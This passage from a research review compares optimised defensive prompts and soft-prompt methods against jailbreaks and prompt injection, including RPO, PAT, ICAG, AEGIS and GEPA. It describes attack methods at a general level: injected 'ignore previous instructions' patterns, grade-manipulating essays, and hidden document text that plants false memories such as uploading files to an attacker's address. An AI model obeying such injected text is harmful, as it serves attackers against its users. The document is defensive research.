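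PAT updates its attack in every round, which would take too much computation in RPO, but it trains against only one kind of attack. In tests by Mo and colleagues, the defence still transferred to attacks not used in training, despite Zhou and colleagues' objection that training against one kind might limit transfer. On Vicuna-7B, the ASR of PAIR fell from 79 to 1 percent, that of TAP from 55 to 2, and that of AutoDAN from 72 to 5. Averaged over five attacks, the ASR fell from 70.8 to 1.8 percent on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6 to 0.8 percent on Llama-2-7B. These rates are for attackers who don't know the prefix. Attackers who know it succeed far more often.

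Some of these results overstate how well PAT works. For GCG, AutoDAN and an attack that supplies examples of compliance, Mo and colleagues judge answers by a list of refusal phrases. PAT's loss rewards answers that begin "I am sorry", so the search optimises almost directly for what this test measures. For PAIR and TAP, GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. An opening apology is less likely to sway GPT-4, but an answer rated 9 still counts as safe. The fall in PAIR's success rate from 79 to 1 percent is still the best evidence in the paper, because the prefix was not optimised against PAIR and GPT-4 did not just check for refusal phrases.

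### How much the search adds to a handwritten prompt

Mo and colleagues compared PAT with Self-Reminder and in-context defence on four models. Their version of Self-Reminder is a short system prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness and to refuse when an answer could be harmful. These are the average attack success rates over the same five attacks, in percent:

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | In-context defence | PAT |
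|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 16.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 15.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 0.8 |

On Llama-2, the search adds almost nothing to robustness. Assuming every attack was run on 100 requests, as GCG was, seven of the 500 attempts succeeded against Self-Reminder and four against PAT. A second run could easily reverse the order. Self-Reminder alone achieves about nine tenths of PAT's reduction in successful jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, and about three quarters on GPT-4.

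Of the models in the table, the search makes a very large difference only for Vicuna, which had the least safety training and which handwritten instructions did little to protect. This suggests that the search is most useful when a model can refuse but handwritten instructions don't reliably make it do so. In that case, a developer who controls the weights might do better to give the model more safety training. For a well-aligned model, PAT's advantage in these experiments is mainly that it reduces performance on ordinary tasks less than Self-Reminder does.

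### Why the two papers can't settle which method is better

Under PAIR, undefended Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 60 percent in Mo and colleagues' experiments, but 4 percent in the RPO paper by Zhou and colleagues, which used JailbreakBench. A defence in the RPO paper could therefore have lowered this model's ASR by at most 4 points, much less than the 56-point difference between the two baselines.

The two teams used different requests, attackers and judges. Mo and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write jailbreaks for requests from AdvBench and to judge the answers. Zhou and colleagues used Mixtral, a weaker open model, to write the jailbreaks and Llama Guard to judge the answers. The difference in judges can't account for most of the gap. Llama Guard missed 61 percent of real jailbreaks in a comparison by Chao and colleagues, but correcting for that would raise Zhou and colleagues' 4 percent only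 to about 10.

The attacker model may matter more. Hong and colleagues tested this with another attack, in which the attacker model writes the prompts. When they changed only that model, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B ranged from 27 to 61 percent. GPT-5.2 was the most capable attacker model but not the most effective, because it sometimes refused to write the attack, while the old Vicuna-13B never refused.

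An attack success rate of 0 percent for RPO and 1 percent for PAT on the same model therefore can't show which defence is stronger. The only fair baseline for each is the undefended rate in its own experiment.

### Moving a string to another model

The search needs gradients, which a firm that rents a closed model can't compute. But the firm can optimise a string on an open model and then add it to the closed model's prompt. RPO's results on the GPT models come from a suffix tuned only on Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues think the suffix transfers because it strengthens the tendency to refuse that most models already have from safety training.

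Mo and colleagues tested transfer among four open models: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A prefix tuned on Llama-3-8B cut the ASR of GCG on Vicuna from 92 to 2 percent. Each model did best with a prefix tuned on itself. Transfer between different models worked best from one Llama to the other, perhaps because their architectures and training data are similar.

For the closed models, Mo and colleagues tuned one prefix on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together. The program adds up the two models' gradients for each token, which is possible only if both models split text into the same tokens. The prefix cut PAIR's ASR from 63 to 5 percent on GPT-3.5 and from 34 to 2 percent on GPT-4. It also worked against handwritten attacks. When requests were encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, the ASR on GPT-3.5 fell from 32 to 2 percent, compared with 13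 percent under Self-Reminder and 27 percent under in-context defence. They conjecture that a garbled prefix carries over to other languages and codes better than plain English does, but they didn't test this against a readable prefix of similar strength.

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 34 to 2 percent with PAT in this experiment, but only from 33.8 to 31.2 percent with RPO on HarmBench. PAT may be the better defence, but the tests also differed. Mo and colleagues took both their training and test requests from AdvBench, while HarmBench contains types of request that were absent from RPO's training. A prefix that seems universal across models can still depend on the kind of request, so PAT would have to be tested on HarmBench to establish whether it is better.

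### Cost, and living with gibberish

Zhou and colleagues estimate that optimising an RPO suffix takes about an eighth as much compute as optimising a GCG suffix. They attribute this to models' existing tendency to refuse harmful requests, which makes the defender's task easier. A simpler explanation is that both searches run for 500 steps, but RPO tests 64 swaps per step, exactly an eighth of GCG's 512. However, RPO scores each swap on 25 instructions, while GCG in their tests tunes each suffix on one, so the comparison depends on whether one counts only the swaps or also the instructions each swap is scored on.

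The strings add only 15 or 20 tokens to each message, so using them takes very little extra compute. The search is also easier to justify if one string protects many models. But the deployer has to repeat the search whenever a new model or attack makes the old string ineffective, and can't tell from the string itself that this has happened.

A person can read "Do not write messages designed to obtain login details" and predict roughly which requests it will affect, but nobody can do that with a string of unrelated tokens. A deployer can't correct such a string by hand when it causes a wrong refusal, or explain to a customer or a regulator what it forbids. They can learn what it does only by testing it, and the tests cover only the attacks and requests that somebody thought of.

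The model may also treat the suffix as part of the user's message. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks why cats rub against people's legs, and the model's reply begins by noting that the end of the message seems to contain a typing error. This happens mainly with short messages, so the researchers suggest adding the suffix only to longer ones. That would leave short messages undefended, and an attacker who learned of the rule could look for a short jailbreak.

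A deployer who also uses a perplexity filter has to run it on the user's message before attaching the defensive string, or the filter may reject the string as gibberish. Zhou and colleagues leave the search for meaningful suffixes to future work.

### From tokens to embeddings

Some later gradient-based work uses prompt tuning, which optimises embeddings instead of real tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model converts a token into before processing it. Greedy coordinate search can only jump between the embeddings of existing tokens. Prompt tuning allows any numbers, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them smoothly, without shortlists or random batches.

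*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds five such artificial tokens in front of the input, about 20,000 numbers in total, and leaves the weights frozen. The tokens defend against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Half of the training examples are clean, and the other half contain an injected instruction. The target for both is the undefended model's answer to the clean version, so the tokens are trained to make the model ignore the injection without changing the style of its answers.

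On the largest test set, with more than 31,000 samples, handwritten injections succeeded 0.24 percent of the time with the tokens in place, averaged over four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The three other defences that don't change the weights all had rates above 11 percent. Against injections optimised with GCG, the tokens lowered the average success rate from 95.2 to 48.8 percent, while the best of the other defences left it at around 70 percent.

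GCG still succeeded nearly half the time, probably because Chen and colleagues trained against two fixed injection patterns and never updated the attacks as the tokens improved. One pattern tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, and the other fakes an answer to the user's task before giving a new instruction. RPO and PAT do update their attacks, so combining their loop with trainable embeddings would be a natural next experiment.

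The optimisation took one hour on four GPUs. Chen and colleagues point out that this is about as much computation as training the weights would need, because the gradient has to pass through the whole model either way. Prompt-level search therefore doesn't necessarily save computation, even when it changes only a few thousand numbers.

Artificial tokens are also harder to deploy than a string. Developers can't type them into a system prompt, so the provider has to add them to the model's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues propose that providers optimise the tokens, release them with the model, and let each developer decide when to switch them on. Anyone can paste an RPO suffix into a prompt, but a developer using a closed model could use the tokens only if the provider offered them.

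*Sysformer* (2025) also keeps the model frozen, but trains a small module that adapts the system prompt to each request rather than using one fixed prompt. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) combines defensive tokens with a change to the weights. It first trains the model with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then freezes the weights and tunes 20 artificial tokens using the same two patterns of injection.

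## Rewriting the prompt in plain language after each round of attacks

A firm that rents a closed model can't use gradients to search for a better system prompt, but it can show a language model the transcript of a successful attack, ask why the defence failed, and request a better prompt. Suppose the system prompt is only "Do not help with fraud", and a con man obtains a phishing email by calling it a scene in a novel. The language model can point out that the prompt doesn't mention fiction, and add "whatever purpose the user gives, fiction included".

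A plain-language rewrite changes a whole sentence, while greedy coordinate search changes one token at a time. The transcript also shows which trick the attack used, and a loss value doesn't. But any explanation of why the attack worked is a guess. The model may have complied for a reason other than the trick, such as the length of the message, and then a rule against the trick will do nothing, however sensible it sounds. The rewrites therefore need testing on the model, just as token swaps do.

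Researchers have used this method against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. A prompt that defends against jailbreaks has to make the model refuse its own user, while one that defends against injection has to keep the model working for the user as it ignores instructions in a document.

### One round of the In-Context Adversarial Game

The In-Context Adversarial Game (ICAG), an elaborate version of this approach for jailbreaks, sets an attack agent against a defence agent (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*). A different Zhou led the work on RPO. By default, GPT-3.5 writes the text for both agents, and the weights of the model under attack don't change.

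The game starts with 80 jailbreaks from public collections, all applied to the same harmful request from AdvBench. The program sends them to the model, and a judge, Llama-3-8B, sorts them into successes and failures.

The attack agent tries to fix the jailbreaks that failed. For each one, the program looks up the five most similar jailbreaks that worked and picks one at random. The agent compares the pair, notes why one got through, and adds the reason to a running list of lessons. It then uses one lesson to rewrite the failed jailbreak, making up to three attempts. AutoDAN supplies more jailbreaks, built around six other requests. The attack agent's instructions end with a slot for a GCG suffix, presumably because GPT-3.5 would otherwise refuse to write jailbreaks.

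The defence agent works on the jailbreaks that succeeded:

1. It writes a similar but milder prompt that the model refuses.
2. It compares the two and proposes a rule that might have stopped the jailbreak.
3. The program puts the rule in front of the jailbreak and sends it again. If the model still complies, the agent has another try, up to three in all.
4. The agent works the successful rules into a list, by adding, editing or deleting entries.

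The agent also studies harmless XSTest questions that the model wrongly refused, and adds rules to the list about what to allow. The finished list becomes the next system prompt. The next round starts from the new jailbreaks and the earlier ones that succeeded.

Retesting in step 3 removes bad explanations, but it tests each rule only on the jailbreak that led to it. The procedure has no step that compares the finished list with the previous prompt, so a worse prompt can replace a better one. A jailbreak also drops out of the attack pool once it fails and the attack agent can't revive it. As a result, a deployer can fix the newest attack while an old one starts working again. Zhou and colleagues saw a mild case on Vicuna, where the attack success rate rose slightly after the third round. They attribute the rise to the defence concentrating on new jailbreaks instead of those it had already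 stopped.

### What ten rounds achieved

Zhou and colleagues tracked the game's progress on a validation set that combined the 80 starting jailbreaks with three other harmful requests. The jailbreaks' success rate fell steeply at first and levelled off after about five rounds. Each round took one to two hours on a single consumer graphics card.

The main test used ten attacks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Five started from AdvBench requests. The other five used 75 handwritten jailbreaks that had played no part in the game, alone or combined with another method. These are the average attack success rates, in percent of attempts. "Best handwritten" is the strongest of Self-Reminder, goal prioritisation and in-context defence on that model, and "round 0" is a prompt that the defence agent wrote from the 80 starting jailbreaks, before the attack agent had done anything:

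| Model | No defence | Best handwritten | ICAG, round 0 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.68 | 19.36 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.55 | 64.54 | 57.32 | 55.96 | 58.45 |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.48 | 55.16 | 55.67 | 51.81 | 50.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The paper reports that ICAG lowers the success rate by an average of 7.99% compared with the best baseline. This figure matches the mean difference between each model's best handwritten result and its best ICAG result (18.88, 8.58, 4.52 and −0.03), so the unit must be percentage points. The calculation uses the best round for each model, chosen after the test results were known. If every model used the prompt from round 10, the lead would be 7.36 points.

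More than half of the total comes from GPT-3.5, where ICAG nearly eliminated successful attacks. On Mistral and Vicuna, from about half to well over half of the attacks still worked, so an average across the four models doesn't reflect the result for any one of them.

Most of the benefit came from the round 0 prompt, for which a language model read 80 varied jailbreaks once and wrote rules about them. On GPT-3.5, this prompt already achieved 99 percent of the eventual reduction. On Mistral, it did slightly better than the prompt from round 10. The later exchange of attacks added much only on Vicuna, about 5 points.

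The quality of the new attacks explains part of this. When the attack agent reworked the test jailbreaks for undefended GPT-3.5, their success rate fell from 12.3 to 8.5 percent, so the defence agent had little new to learn from. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker having few successful examples to imitate. On Vicuna, reworking the jailbreaks raised the rate from 55.2 to 87.7 percent, and the later rounds helped. Mistral's attacker also became much stronger, but its defence didn't improve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks lead to more complicated rules, which are harder for weaker models to follow.

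### Seen attacks, unseen attacks and a change of questions

Zhou and colleagues describe all ten test attacks as unseen, but AutoDAN produced some of the jailbreaks used in the game. The table shows the success rate without any defence and with the prompt from round 10, in percent:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (used in the game) | 61 → 0 | 79 → 61 | 68 → 21 |
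| GCG | 74 → 0 | 69 → 35 | 62 → 41 |
| PAIR | 40 → 0 | 50 → 4 | 20 → 2 |
| Combination 2 | 90 → 0 | 86 → 76 | 94 → 85 |
| New handwritten jailbreaks | 12 → 0 | 73 → 62 | 55 → 45 |

Combination 2 stacks several simpler tricks in one message. ICAG did not protect clearly better against AutoDAN, the attack used in its game, than against other attacks. On Mistral, it protected much better against PAIR and GCG than against AutoDAN. On Vicuna, plain Self-Reminder cut AutoDAN's success rate to 10 percent, compared with 20 percent for ICAG. The rules seem to make the model refuse more readily in general, and their effect seems to depend more on the model than on the attacks they were written for.

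ICAG's lead over handwritten prompts also depends on which harmful requests the test contains. The five tests built on handwritten jailbreaks used only five requests. Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with five others and called the results similar. That was true for ICAG but not for the baselines. On GPT-3.5, the success rate of Combination 2 against Self-Reminder fell from 83 to 12 percent. Across the four models, ICAG's average lead over the best handwritten prompt on these five attacks shrank from 6.4 to 2.2 points, so five requests are too few to show whether the lead is large or small.

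In ICAG, the instructions for rewriting the prompt and the model that does the rewriting appear to matter more than the comparison with a milder prompt. When Zhou and colleagues replaced ICAG's instructions for reflection and rule-writing with the template from Self-Reminder, the average attack success rate on GPT-3.5 after five rounds rose from 0.7 to 20.2 percent, almost entirely because the Combination 2 attack started working again. Using Llama-3-8B instead of GPT-3.5 to write the rules raised the average on Mistral from 56.0 to 63.7 percent. Leaving out the comparison with a milder prompt slightly improved the result on GPT-3.5.

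### Moving the rules to another model

A prompt in plain English should transfer easily, since any model can read it. Zhou and colleagues report that moving a prompt to a model it wasn't written for raised the attack success rate by an average of 2.86 percentage points. Averaging the twelve possible moves between the four models gives 2.89, close to the reported figure.

The average is low partly because three of the twelve transfers were to Llama-3, which hardly any attack could break with or without a defensive prompt. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from an average attack success rate of 0.7 percent with its own prompt to 12.1 percent with Vicuna's. Most of that increase came from Combination 2 on AdvBench requests, which succeeded 1.7 percent of the time with GPT-3.5's own prompt, 51.7 percent with Mistral's and 83.5 percent with Vicuna's. A deployer who used Vicuna's prompt on GPT-3.5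 would have been safe from GCG and PAIR but almost undefended against Combination 2.

Nobody should expect a precise effect from some of the rules, because they describe things a chatbot can't do just by reading a sentence. GPT-3.5's prompt has four rules, one of which is to flag suspicious requests for human review. Vicuna's has 22, including one for a system that monitors how quickly users consume tokens. Mistral's has 18 and calls for "multi-factor authentication methods". The defence agent was told to begin each strategy with the word "Implement", and the strategies it wrote read like tasks for a software team. It was also told to stop adding rules once there were more than ten, but the Vicuna and Mistral prompts went well past that.

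Even so, the prompt stopped nearly every attack on GPT-3.5. The model probably responded to the repeated message that requests might be harmful, which would also fit the sharp rise in refusals of harmless questions. If so, the explanations in the list contributed little to the prompt's effect.

### Genetic search over readable text

*Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) produces variations on a readable sentence and keeps those that score well, leaving out the explanations. It adapts the genetic algorithm that AutoDAN uses to write jailbreaks.

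GPT-4 first paraphrases a starting sentence several times. The program attaches each version to a harmful request and to a harmless one. As in PAT, the score combines the probability of a recorded refusal to the harmful request with the probability of a normal answer to the harmless one. Xiong and colleagues gave the normal answer ten times the weight of the refusal on Llama-2-7B, and reversed the weights on Mistral-7B, which had less safety training.

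To create the next generation, the program replaces words with synonyms, exchanges pieces of text between high-scoring prompts and occasionally has GPT-4 rewrite a prompt. It repeats this for 100 steps on one pair of requests, then starts the next pair with the surviving prompts.

The search needs no gradients, but it needs the probability of a prescribed answer, which providers of closed models don't usually reveal. Its harmful requests are 100 plain instructions from AdvBench. Because attacks are introduced only after the search ends, the method optimises the prompt without adversarial training.

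These are the average success rates over six attacks prepared against the undefended models, in percent:

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 98.5 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.3 | 48.2 |
| Goal prioritisation | 10.0 | 22.2 |
| RPO | 16.8 | not tested |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Xiong and colleagues' results add to the doubts about RPO. The RPO paper reported that GCG never succeeded against RPO on Llama-2, but they measured a 19 percent success rate with the published suffix. They also tested a second published suffix on Starling-7B, the open model it was tuned for, and it lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 99 to 98 percent.

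The sentence selected for Mistral was "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." The phrase "defective components" probably came from repeated synonym swaps that began with "harmful content". The instruction to say "I'm sorry" is a bigger problem, because the tests detected refusals using a list of phrases that included "I'm sorry". (The appendix states this rule backwards, evidently by mistake.) The fall from 98.5 to 2.0 percent therefore doesn't measure how much harmful content the prompt prevented.

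On Llama-2 the best sentence was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," which mentions neither safety nor refusal. Some of its effect could come from its position at the end of the user's message. A GCG string is tuned to stand directly before the model's answer, and any sentence placed between them might stop it from working. But when Xiong and colleagues ran GCG again with the sentence in place, it succeeded only 12 percent of the time, so separating the string from the answer doesn't explain the whole effect. A neutral sentence in the same position would be a useful control.

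Another starting sentence led to a patch that is almost a copy of Self-Reminder: "Remember, you must stay alert, Llama-2, and avoid producing harmful or misleading content!" The small change in wording helped only against ready-made attacks, which had an average success rate of 2.5 percent against this patch and 6.3 percent against Self-Reminder. Attacks that took the defence into account succeeded about 24 percent of the time against both.

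Position made a larger difference. Xiong and colleagues optimised three patches to go before the user's message and three to go after it. When GCG could adapt to the patches, it succeeded 57 percent of the time against those placed before the message and 15 percent of the time against those placed after it. A system prompt always comes before the user's message, so a defender who can only change the system prompt is limited to the weaker position.

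### Criticism used as a gradient

A student who knows that a language model will mark an essay can hide a request for full marks in it. Students tried this kind of attack, called prompt injection, in a National Taiwan University course that used a language model for grading. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence tested on the students' attempts. The system writes a detection prompt to place after the essay, so that the model checks whether the text above contains an attempt to influence the grade. The results are detection rates, so they aren't comparable with the attack success rates for jailbreaks.

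Attacker and defender take turns for eight rounds. While one side is fixed, the other improves its prompts as follows:

1. The program collects cases that the current prompt got wrong. For the defender, these are injections it missed and honest essays it flagged.
2. It describes the errors in words and adds earlier criticisms of the same prompt.
3. A language model reads the description and says how the prompt should change.
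4. The model edits the prompt accordingly.
5. The program scores the new prompts and keeps the best few.

The criticism in step 3 is called a "textual gradient", a term from ProTeGi, a 2023 prompt optimiser. Like a gradient, it gives a direction in which to change the prompt, but it isn't calculated from the error, and even a tiny change in that direction isn't guaranteed to help. AEGIS therefore uses the scores in step 5 to reject changes that don't help, a selection step that ICAG lacks.

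A defence prompt's score is the average of two rates: the share of injected essays it catches and the share of honest ones it passes. An attack's score is the average of its success rate, which seems to mean how often it escapes detection, and its effect on the grade:

$$\Delta S=\frac{S_{\text{attacked}}-S_{\text{honest}}}{S_{\max}-S_{\text{honest}}}$$

An attack that raises an essay's grade from 6 to 8 out of 10 gets a score of (8 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.5. The formula divides the gain by the largest gain possible, so going from 8 to 9 earns a higher score than going from 1 to 2.

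Liu and colleagues optimised the prompts on 50 essays written by a GPT model. They then tested them on students' work, with 143 essays that contained injections and 100 that didn't. GPT-4.1-mini did the work throughout, and the results are averages of three runs, in percent:

| Detector | Injections caught | Honest essays passed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 26 | 98 |
| Perplexity filter | 54 | 73 |
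| Llama Guard | 61 | 81 |
| AEGIS, start | 8 | 99 |
| AEGIS, round 2 | 75 | 88 |
| AEGIS, round 8 | 84 | 89 |

AEGIS did well in going from generated essays to real students' tricks, which is a serious test. The comparison with the handwritten prompt is less fair than it looks. Liu and colleagues chose the 143 essays because they had got past the course's defence and earned full marks, and the handwritten prompt is a revised version of that defence, so it was bound to miss many of them. The comparison between rounds doesn't have this problem, and there the detection rate rose from 8 to 84 percent.

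As in ICAG, most of the gain came early. The first round raised detection to 68 percent, and the remaining seven added 16 points. But Liu and colleagues found that a defender trained against a fixed set of attacks did almost perfectly on those and worse on new ones. That seems to contradict ICAG's results, in which new attacks added little. The reason may be that ICAG began with 80 jailbreaks written by many people, while AEGIS had to generate its own attacks from a few initial categories. A deployer with a large and varied collection of real attacks may have less need for an artificial attacker.

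The first prompt instructs the model to look for content unrelated to the task. By round 4, the prompt mentions subtle, conditional and positively framed suggestions, and instructs the model to count any uncertainty as an injection. By round 8, it instructs the model to treat the text before and after the essay as one context, probably because the program inserts each attack in both places. A model can actually follow these rules, unlike ICAG's demand for authentication.

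Liu and colleagues say that criticism must be based on both error rates, because a defender given feedback only on missed injections starts flagging honest essays. But their plot of honest essays passed shows no obvious difference between the variants, so the data don't support this claim. Removing the store of earlier criticisms did more harm, making final performance about 15 to 20 percent worse.

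The attack success rate of 1.0 in AEGIS's abstract is for its own attacker against the handwritten prompt, so it does not show that the defence failed. After eight rounds, every attack escaped detection and received the top grade.

AEGIS's prompts transferred between models much less evenly than ICAG's average suggests for jailbreaks. The final prompt, written on GPT-4.1-mini, caught 98 percent of injections on Gemini-2.5-flash, 39 percent on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 15 percent on GPT-4.1-nano. Liu and colleagues also ran the process from scratch on other models. After four rounds, flash-lite caught 89 percent with the prompt developed on it, compared with 21 percent with the GPT-4.1-mini prompt from the same stage. GPT-4.1-nano caught only 34 percent with its own prompt. Repeating the search fixed flash-lite's problem, which was the prompt, but nano itself was probably too weak to recognise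 a subtle injection.

### GEPA and false memories

GEPA, a general-purpose prompt optimiser from 2025, combines written criticism with evolutionary search. A language model reads transcripts, describes what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. The program keeps a population of candidate prompts, including some that do best on different examples, so that a prompt with a good average score doesn't replace all the others.

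Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used GEPA to protect assistants that remember things about their users. In this form of prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a document, and the assistant that reads it saves a false memory, for example that the user likes a certain brand of drink or wants every exported file uploaded to a certain address. The memory can then influence later conversations that don't include the document.

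The attack is itself the product of a search. One model proposes a template for the hidden text, another explains why it failed, and the first revises it. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a system prompt telling the assistant not to form memories from such material, and had GEPA refine it against evasive attacks. Finally, they reran the attacker's search with access to the defended prompt format. The table shows how often the false memory was saved, in percent of 500 documents whose hidden text targeted the assistant's beliefs or preferences:

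| Model | No defence | Handwritten prompt | GEPA prompt | GEPA prompt, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that automatic rewriting can succeed where a person's first attempt fails. On GPT-5.4, a direct instruction not to save such memories was almost useless, while the optimised one stopped every attack. Even with the optimised instruction, the assistants still saved memories when users asked them directly. The models are also far more recent than those in the jailbreak experiments.

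However, the person's attempt was deliberately plain, so the comparison doesn't show what an expert could have written in a day. The plain version was already enough on Gemini.

On Kimi-K2.6, the GEPA prompt cut the attack success rate from 95.0 to 6.2 percent, but the adapted attack raised it back up to 64.6 percent. The adapted attack was less effective when the false memory was meant to trigger actions, such as sending out data. On 200 documents of that kind, it succeeded 37.5 percent of the time on Kimi and at most 7 percent on the other five models.

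For Kimi, marking the document worked better than optimising the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues put the document between tags that label it as untrusted and added a reminder not to form memories from anything inside them. In the test with 500 documents, the adapted attack succeeded only 3.2 percent of the time, even without an optimised prompt. On GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 84.0 and 67.4 percent of the adapted attacks, respectively, succeeded despite the same tags, and the GEPA prompt defended much better.

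## Prompts that adapt to the request, the model or new attacks

An attacker can revise a message after every refusal, but a system prompt stays fixed until somebody repeats the search that produced it. On Kimi-K2.6, rerunning the attacker's search undid most of the GEPA prompt's protection.

A fixed prompt also applies the same defensive text to every request. Obidov and colleagues give the example of a student who "bombed" a test and wants help apologising to the professor. Text strict enough to stop someone who wants to build a bomb may also stop the student. A prompt that works on one model can also fail on another, as the AEGIS prompt did on smaller models.

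Researchers have since built defences that adapt to the attack, the request or the model. Most train new parameters, so a deployer can't paste them in as text.

### Learning while the attack is under way

PAIR and similar attacks use each refusal to write a better jailbreak. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin use the same refusals to improve the defence. They add a small language model, the rewriter, which edits the user's message and sends only the edited version to the target model. The rewriter does not change the system prompt.

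The rewriter learns in three stages:

1. It practises turning jailbreaks back into the plain harmful requests inside them, which the target is more likely to refuse.
2. It tries different edits, the target answers each one, and the program rewards edits that lead to refusals of jailbreaks and good answers to harmless questions.
3. It keeps learning after deployment. When the target refuses a message, the program assumes that the message was harmful and trains the rewriter to make that refusal more likely. It does this once every five inputs.

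For a jailbreak, let *y* be the target's answer, *r* a model refusal and *a* a harmful answer, and let *S* measure the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. Leaving out a tiny constant, the reward in stage 2 is

$$R=S(y,r)-\max\Big(\frac{S(y,a)-S(a,r)}{1-S(a,r)},\,0\Big)$$

The first term rewards answers that resemble a refusal. The second penalises answers that are closer to the harmful answer than the refusal is. Suppose the similarity between the harmful answer and the refusal, *S*(*a*, *r*), is 0.4, and the target's answer scores 0.5 against the refusal and 0.7 against the harmful answer. The penalty is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For harmless questions, *a* is a good answer, and *a* and *r* swap places in the formula. The program needs only the target's answers, so the method works on closed models.

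An attacker who sends dozens of nearly identical messages could push the rewriter too far in one direction. The program therefore keeps a running average of past gradients. It splits each new gradient into a part that points the same way as this average, $g_\parallel$, and the rest, $g_\perp$, and almost removes the repeated part:

$$g'=0.01\,g_\parallel+g_\perp$$

It also retrains the rewriter on a few of the original prompts, so that it doesn't forget what it learned before deployment.

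The table shows average attack success rates in percent, as judged by Llama Guard. The attacks were AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and LLMStinger, which trains its attacker model by reinforcement learning. The two open models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, were also tested against an improved version of GCG. Prompt restoration, the best competing defence on average, uses a second model to infer the user's real request from the target's answer. The paper's "GPT-4" is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model.

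| Model | No defence | Prompt restoration | Rewriter, no online learning | Rewriter, online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8 | 52.8 | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84.4 | 61.4 | 53.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.2 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 32.4 |

Online learning accounts for over a third of the total reduction in attack success on each model. The test was harder than replaying old jailbreaks because the attacks ran against the defended models and the rewriter's earlier training excluded the attack being tested. Between a quarter and just over a third of the attacks still worked.

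The rewriter kept learning throughout an evaluation set with about 2,000 harmful requests, so it probably processed many examples of each attack method. The first attacker to use a new method would face a defence closer to the version without online learning. The averages don't show how quickly the protection builds up.

On Llama 3, leaving out the gradient damping raised the success rate by 10.9 points, about half the gain from online learning, while leaving out the retraining on original prompts raised it by only 1.1 points.

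A weakness of the program is that it updates the defence only when it detects a refusal, using a list of 208 phrases. It therefore learns from failed jailbreaks but not from successful ones, which helps if the successful message resembles the failed attempts. If the target wrongly refuses a harmless question, the program treats the question as harmful and makes the mistake more likely to recur. An attacker could provoke such refusals on purpose.

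Kaneko and colleagues also compared their method with three defences that use the model's gradients or internal activity and don't learn during an attack. Their method's average lead on the two open models was at most 5.3 points, and one of the three defences, JBShield, did slightly better than it in two of fifteen comparisons. A deployer with access to the model's internals may therefore gain little from a defence that learns during an attack.

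### Soft prompts and the refusal direction

A firm that runs its own model can also train a soft prompt, a sequence of freely adjustable embeddings such as Chen and colleagues' five artificial tokens.

Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) was an early defence of this kind. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that an early Mistral model still complied with 55 percent of harmful requests when given a short handwritten safety prompt. They reasoned that since a basic safety prompt is easy to write, a program could start from one and improve it.

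RPO and PAT tune their strings to make the words of a refusal more likely. DRO instead changes the model's representation of a request, which is the set of numbers the model computes while processing the text. It first estimates a refusal direction, the direction in which representations move as the model becomes more likely to refuse. It then adjusts the soft prompt to move the representations of harmful requests in this direction and those of harmless requests in the opposite direction.

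After training, DRO adds the same soft prompt to every request and relies on the frozen model to respond differently when the request is harmful.

### A new system prompt for every message

*Sysformer* produces a different soft prompt for each message. Sharma, Jin and colleagues train a network that takes the embeddings of the system prompt and the user's message and outputs a changed system prompt of the same length. The frozen model receives the changed prompt followed by the original message.

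The network uses attention, an operation that lets each token draw information from other tokens. In each of its two blocks, the tokens of the system prompt first draw on one another (self-attention) and then on the user's message (cross-attention). If *P* stands for the message's embeddings and $\hat S^{(0)}$ for those of the original system prompt, block *l* computes

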